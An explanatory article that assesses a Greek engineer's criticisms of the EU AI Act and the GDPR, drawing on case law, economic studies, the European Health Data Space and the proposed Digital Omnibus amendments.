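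The European Court of Justice's 2008 judgment in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* shows how such a case might go. The emissions trading directive covered steel but left out the chemical and non-ferrous metal sectors, which include plastics and aluminium. French steel companies objected, and France's highest administrative court asked the Court whether the directive was valid.

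The Court of Justice of the European Union first considered whether the sectors were comparable, given the purpose of the directive. It decided that they were, because all greenhouse gas emissions can contribute to dangerous climate change. It also accepted that inclusion put the steel companies at a disadvantage, but found the difference in treatment justified. In its summary, the Court explained that legislators have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices that require complex assessments, but must base those choices on objective criteria suited to their aim. Legislators may also introduce a complex system step by step, according to the summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

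The maker of hiring software could easily lose at the first step. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Court might find that losing a job opportunity is not comparable to missing out on a date. Even if the Court found them comparable, legislators have broad discretion and may regulate some uses first and add others later.

Even so, *Arcelor* gives Pitas some support. Legislators must show that objective criteria exist, and in that case they had numbers to cite. The chemical industry had so many installations that including them would have made the new scheme hard to run, and non-ferrous metals emitted far less than steel. Defenders of Annex III would have fewer numbers to offer. They could point to existing law on discrimination at work and to the effect of hiring decisions on people's livelihoods. That would probably be enough, because an objective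 criterion does not have to be a measurement, but a badly explained entry on the list could be at serious risk in court.

### "Stable and provable principles"

Pitas told To Vima that legislation must rest on "stable and provable principles". He named no such principles in that interview or in his 2024 remarks on risk.

As an engineer, he may have been thinking of measurable properties such as error rates, though this is a guess. American regulators have used a numerical test for hiring discrimination since 1978. If an employer selects 30 of 100 male applicants and 18 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is 60% of the men's. Regulators generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of discrimination.

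Such a test is objective once everyone has accepted the 80% figure, but somebody had to choose it. The test also needs results from real or simulated applicants, which a provider may not have when it first decides whether its system is high-risk. Under the AI Act, most measurement comes after classification, when providers of high-risk systems must test them and declare how accurate they are.

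## His case that data protection holds back European AI

Pitas made his case against the GDPR in the same two interviews, again briefly. He thinks the law keeps European researchers and companies from using the data that AI systems learn from. He made four claims:

- Universities already have trouble collecting data for AI research and development because of the GDPR, his example of overregulation (2024).
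- European technology policy puts data protection ahead of using Europe's data, above all the data in its healthcare systems, which could create a thriving market (2025).
- Europe lets American companies, such as OpenAI, exploit its data for their own progress (2025).
- Both the GDPR and the AI Act need adjusting if they are to help Europe's science and economy (2025).

He named no project that the GDPR had stopped, gave no figures and did not say which of its rules causes the trouble.

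Pitas attributes Europe's lag to several causes besides data protection law. When To Vima asked him why Europe was behind, he answered that its companies are less interested in innovation than American ones and that the Chinese are more aggressive, without mentioning regulation. Data protection came up two questions later, in an answer he began with Europe's poor use of research results. For Greece, he also blamed insufficient funding and IT companies' dependence on state projects. He never estimated how much of the gap the law explains, but from these answers he seems to consider it a secondary cause.

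Pitas also played down the importance of money, citing DeepSeek as proof that a cheap model can succeed. Presidente (2025), in *The Technological Paradigm, Stupid*, a policy brief from Bocconi University, disagrees. He finds that the EU and the United States have similar levels of public spending and that the gap is in private investment. American companies also entered the market for digital services early and have collected user data for two decades. If Presidente is right, loosening the GDPR would let European companies collect more data, but they would still be far behind.

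The claim about American companies needs qualifying, because the GDPR also binds foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. According to *AI at Risk in the EU* (Arnal, 2025), the Irish data protection authority accounted for 87% of GDPR fines across the EU in its 2023 report, and most of them were against Meta. American companies' advantage in Europe is that they can afford the lawyers and fines.

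### Filming people from a drone

Suppose a university laboratory wants to train a detector that finds people stranded by floods. It flies a drone over a town and records ten hours of video, in which some residents are recognisable.

The laboratory cannot realistically ask everyone in the street for consent, so it would probably rely on the university's task in the public interest. Article 5 of the GDPR requires it to film for a stated purpose, collect no more than it needs and delete the footage when it no longer needs it. It must also inform people, for example with signs and a web page. European regulators treat filming people as collecting data directly from them, and the GDPR has no exemption for direct collection when researchers find informing people too laborious. The laboratory may also have to formally assess the project's impact on privacy.

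Article 9's stricter rules for special categories of data cover a face in a video only if software uses it to identify the person. A detector that only draws a box around each human figure does not do that. But the footage might reveal something about a person's health, for example by showing them being carried into an ambulance. The laboratory could then rely on the exception for scientific research.

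The GDPR makes other concessions to research. Article 5 treats research as compatible with the purpose for which data was first collected, so the laboratory could reuse footage that the university had filmed for a traffic study. It could also keep the footage longer. Article 89 lets national law restrict people's rights to see their data or object to its use where those rights would seriously impair the research, and Greece has done this.

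In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, and research that can be done without identifying anyone must be done that way. A detector trained on footage from 50 metres up learns mostly from the shapes of bodies, so the laboratory could blur faces and number plates with little harm to its data. Once nobody can reasonably identify the people in the footage, it is anonymous and the GDPR no longer applies to it. A laboratory that studied facial expressions could not blur faces without ruining its data.

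So the GDPR allows the project but requires a good deal of preparation. That fits Pitas's complaint about "problems" with data collection. He did not claim that the law prevents such research.

The AI Act requires much less at this stage because it exempts research. The exemption does not cover real-world tests of a future product, such as a trial with the fire brigade during an actual flood.

The exemption ends when the laboratory founds a company to sell the detector, as Lilian Mitrou pointed out in Parianos Typos. If emergency services used the detector to decide whom to rescue first, it would probably be high-risk. The company would then have to document where the training data came from and for what purpose the laboratory had collected any personal data. A laboratory that kept poor records while it was exempt would have to reconstruct them. The company would also need its own legal basis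 under the GDPR to process any footage that still showed identifiable people, and selling a product may not count as research.

Both laws therefore become harder to comply with when research turns into a product, the stage where Pitas thinks Europe performs worst. He has not made this argument himself, but it supports his case better than his general remark about universities does.

### What economists have measured

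The best-known studies of the GDPR's costs concern companies, so they do not test what Pitas said about universities.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to his point about data. The researchers used seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare companies in the EU with similar ones in the United States. After the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than the American ones. The researchers estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data. Legislators intended some of this reduction, since companies also store less when they delete old customer records they never needed.

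Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in the Google Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps off the market and that the number of new apps fell by half. They counted the lost apps as a harm to users but did not put a value on the privacy users gained.

Presidente cites a study he wrote with Carl Benedikt Frey, in which they compared the performance of companies worldwide that were more exposed to the EU market with that of less exposed ones, before and after 2018. In the 2022 version, the GDPR reduced the profits of exposed companies by 8% and their sales by 2%. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. This supports Pitas's view that the American giants fare best. But the exposed companies included foreign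 ones that sell in Europe, so the 8% does not measure how far European companies fell behind their rivals.

All three studies mainly describe the years before companies began training large language models on much of the internet. Presidente has summarised more recent work, done with Frey and a third economist, that deals directly with AI. They found that strict privacy rules had led European developers to experiment with methods that need less data. One is transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another. The drone laboratory could take a model trained on ordinary photographs and train it further on a few thousand aerial images. Presidente thinks such methods are Europe's best chance, because it is unlikely to win with methods that need a lot of data, but he also argues that the rules discourage start-ups from taking risks.

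### The law or the authorities

Judith Arnal, an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels and the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid, agrees that the GDPR is holding back European AI, but blames how authorities apply it. Her main evidence is a comparison with the United Kingdom, which kept essentially the same law after leaving the EU.

In May 2024 Meta told users that it would train its AI model on their Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. The privacy organisation noyb complained to 11 European authorities on 6 June, and Meta suspended the plan eight days later. It also paused in Britain, but after talks with the British regulator it announced on 13 September that it would go ahead there. The Irish authority instead asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion. The Board published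 its opinion on 17 December, but national authorities still had to apply it case by case. Meta began training on Europeans' posts in late May 2025, more than eight months after its British announcement.

Arnal counts up to 46 different views of the GDPR: 27 from the member states, 16 from the German federal states and three from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Her most relevant example for researchers comes from a European Commission report, in which companies and other organisations complained that authorities in three member states disagreed about the right legal basis for a clinical trial. She wants the Board to have more staff and the power to give binding answers quickly.

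The British comparison is good evidence that the same legal text can produce faster decisions, but it is a single case, and the British regulator never formally approved Meta's plan. Quick decisions can also be wrong. Still, Arnal's explanation would fit many of a laboratory's problems. If its lawyers cannot find out which legal basis to use, a clear answer would help more than a weaker law.

*We should revise the GDPR to unlock Europe's digital future* (2025), a commentary from her own institute, CEPS, is closer to Pitas's view. It argues that the text of the GDPR itself needs changing. Small businesses should not have the same duties as global technology companies, it says, and it proposes grading duties by company size and volume of data. The commentary calls this a risk-based approach, but size and volume can be counted, which would partly meet Pitas's objection to risk. It offers no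 data for its claim that the GDPR is stifling innovation.

The news agency's 2024 article placed Mitrou's answer directly after Pitas's complaint. She called data protection "a constitutional choice" about the kind of country people want to live in, and acknowledged that it has a cost. In her view, Europe can combine innovation with fundamental rights if researchers and companies practise doing so and somebody invests in it. She added that developers also build their systems for European consumers, so they have a reason to meet European standards.

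This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks an 8% loss of profit settles the matter. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Greek constitution both protect personal data, and legislators cannot drop a right because it is expensive. But the Charter allows data to be used without consent if the law lays down another legitimate basis. That leaves room for easier research rules with good safeguards, so Mitrou's principle does not rule out the adjustments Pitas wants. He and Mitrou may disagree mainly about how much cost is acceptable.

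### Paying people for their data

In 2024, Pitas proposed his own remedy, a legal framework for the transparent use of personal and company data in AI development. Citizens would volunteer their data and the companies that benefited would pay them, though he did not say who would set the price. He expected this to help AI and create a new global market in data.

A simple formula gives an idea of the amounts. If a company has annual revenue R from a product and pays a share s of it to N contributors, each receives

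p = s × R / N.

Suppose a company earns €100 million a year from software that reads X-rays, and splits 5% of that equally among the million patients whose images it used. Each patient gets €5 a year, before the cost of running the scheme. If the software needed images from only 10,000 people with a rare disease, each would get €500. A chatbot company with €10 billion in revenue and 200 million contributors would pay each of them €2.50 at the same 5% rate. These figures are invented, but most people would receive little unless their data were scarce.

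Payment is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement that consent be freely given. A poor person may find €500 hard to refuse, while €5 pressures nobody but may attract few volunteers. People who volunteer because they need the money may differ from others, so a medical system trained mainly on their data could work less well for everyone else. Some data also concerns people who haven't consented, since a volunteer's genetic test, for example, can reveal something about their sister.

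Volunteers could also withdraw their consent. Training done before then remains lawful, but the company must stop using their data and normally delete it. A withdrawal could affect the trained model too if the model is not anonymous. According to the EDPB's opinion of December 2024, authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, which requires a very low likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from it. Companies would presumably pay less for data that the seller can take back.

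The 2024 proposal helps to reconcile Pitas's complaint about overregulation with his 2022 lecture, because it is a version of an idea he presented there. In his lecture slides, he described personal data as a "new gold-rush", in which companies cheat users by giving them free web services in exchange for their data. He called the regulation of this market too weak, and his solution was to "protect and valorize personal data", meaning to give it a value, using blockchain technologies.

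The two complaints are consistent if he wants strict rules for platforms that take data without paying and easier ones for universities and for companies that pay willing volunteers. He has not drawn that distinction, and the GDPR reflects it only in part, through its research provisions. His tone is harder to reconcile, since in 2022 he wanted to protect personal data and in 2025 he gave its protection as an example of "political correctness".

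### The European Health Data Space

The EU has already passed a law to open up the health data that Pitas thinks Europe wastes. Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space, entered into force on 26 March 2025, around the time of his interview with To Vima. He did not mention the regulation, although it does much of what he asked for.

A researcher or company will apply to a national health data access body for a permit and explain what the data is for. Training AI for healthcare is among the permitted purposes, while advertising and refusing someone insurance are not. If the body grants the permit, hospitals and other holders must supply the data. The applicant then analyses the data, without patients' names, in a secure computing environment and can take out only anonymous results. Article 61(3) forbids users to try to identify anyone. Member states cite this ban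 as a model in comments on the Digital Omnibus that Table.Media (2026) published.

The Health Data Space includes patients unless they opt out, and they receive no money. Applicants pay fees, but these cover the cost of providing the data. Pitas's scheme would include only people who volunteered, and companies would pay them. The Health Data Space should produce more complete data, because most people never change a default. It also avoids much of the trouble with withdrawn consent, since opting out does not affect permits already granted. Pitas's scheme gives people more say and a share of the profits, and patients who dislike helping companies for free may well prefer it.

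The main weakness of the Health Data Space is that it takes effect slowly. Most of its rules on research and other secondary uses apply only from March 2029, and those for some kinds of data, including genetic data, apply from 2031. It also does not help a laboratory that films floods.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Pitas asked for the GDPR to be adjusted, and the Commission proposed adjustments a few months later. Unlike the amendments to the AI Act, these have not yet become law.

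The part on research would help universities most. Muldowney and O'Hara, in *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*, explain that the Commission wants to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time and to confirm that researchers can reuse data without checking whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The bill would also relax the duty to inform people about the use of their data in certain circumstances, which could spare the drone laboratory some work. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, are critical of much of the bill but welcomed a common notion of research in their press release (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). One flaw is that the Commission defined research differently in its amendments to the Data Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers*.

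The Commission proposed that developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest for companies. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* lists the conditions: the company must need the data, weigh its interest against people's rights, use as little data as possible and let anyone object unconditionally. The data protection authorities thought a special provision was unnecessary because companies can already rely on legitimate interest in some cases, as Meta did.

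This change would do little for Pitas's university. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, which probably include research at a state university. The change would help American companies, which he complained already profit from Europe's data, at least as much as European ones. It would also undermine his payment scheme, because a company that may use data for free until someone objects has little reason to pay for it.

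The most disputed proposal concerned the definition of personal data. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) explains that data would no longer count as personal for a company that was not reasonably likely to be able to identify anyone from it, even if another company could. If a hospital replaced patients' names with codes and kept the key, a developer who received the coded records might fall outside the GDPR. The authorities objected strongly. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) reports that they also regretted the lack of a full impact assessment, so legislators have no thorough official estimate of the changes' benefits and drawbacks.

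The member states agreed on their Council position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data and added standards for replacing names with codes. They would also allow sensitive data to be used in AI training, with new safeguards. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train AI on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

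Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl expected one in February 2027, but in December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of a dispute within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.
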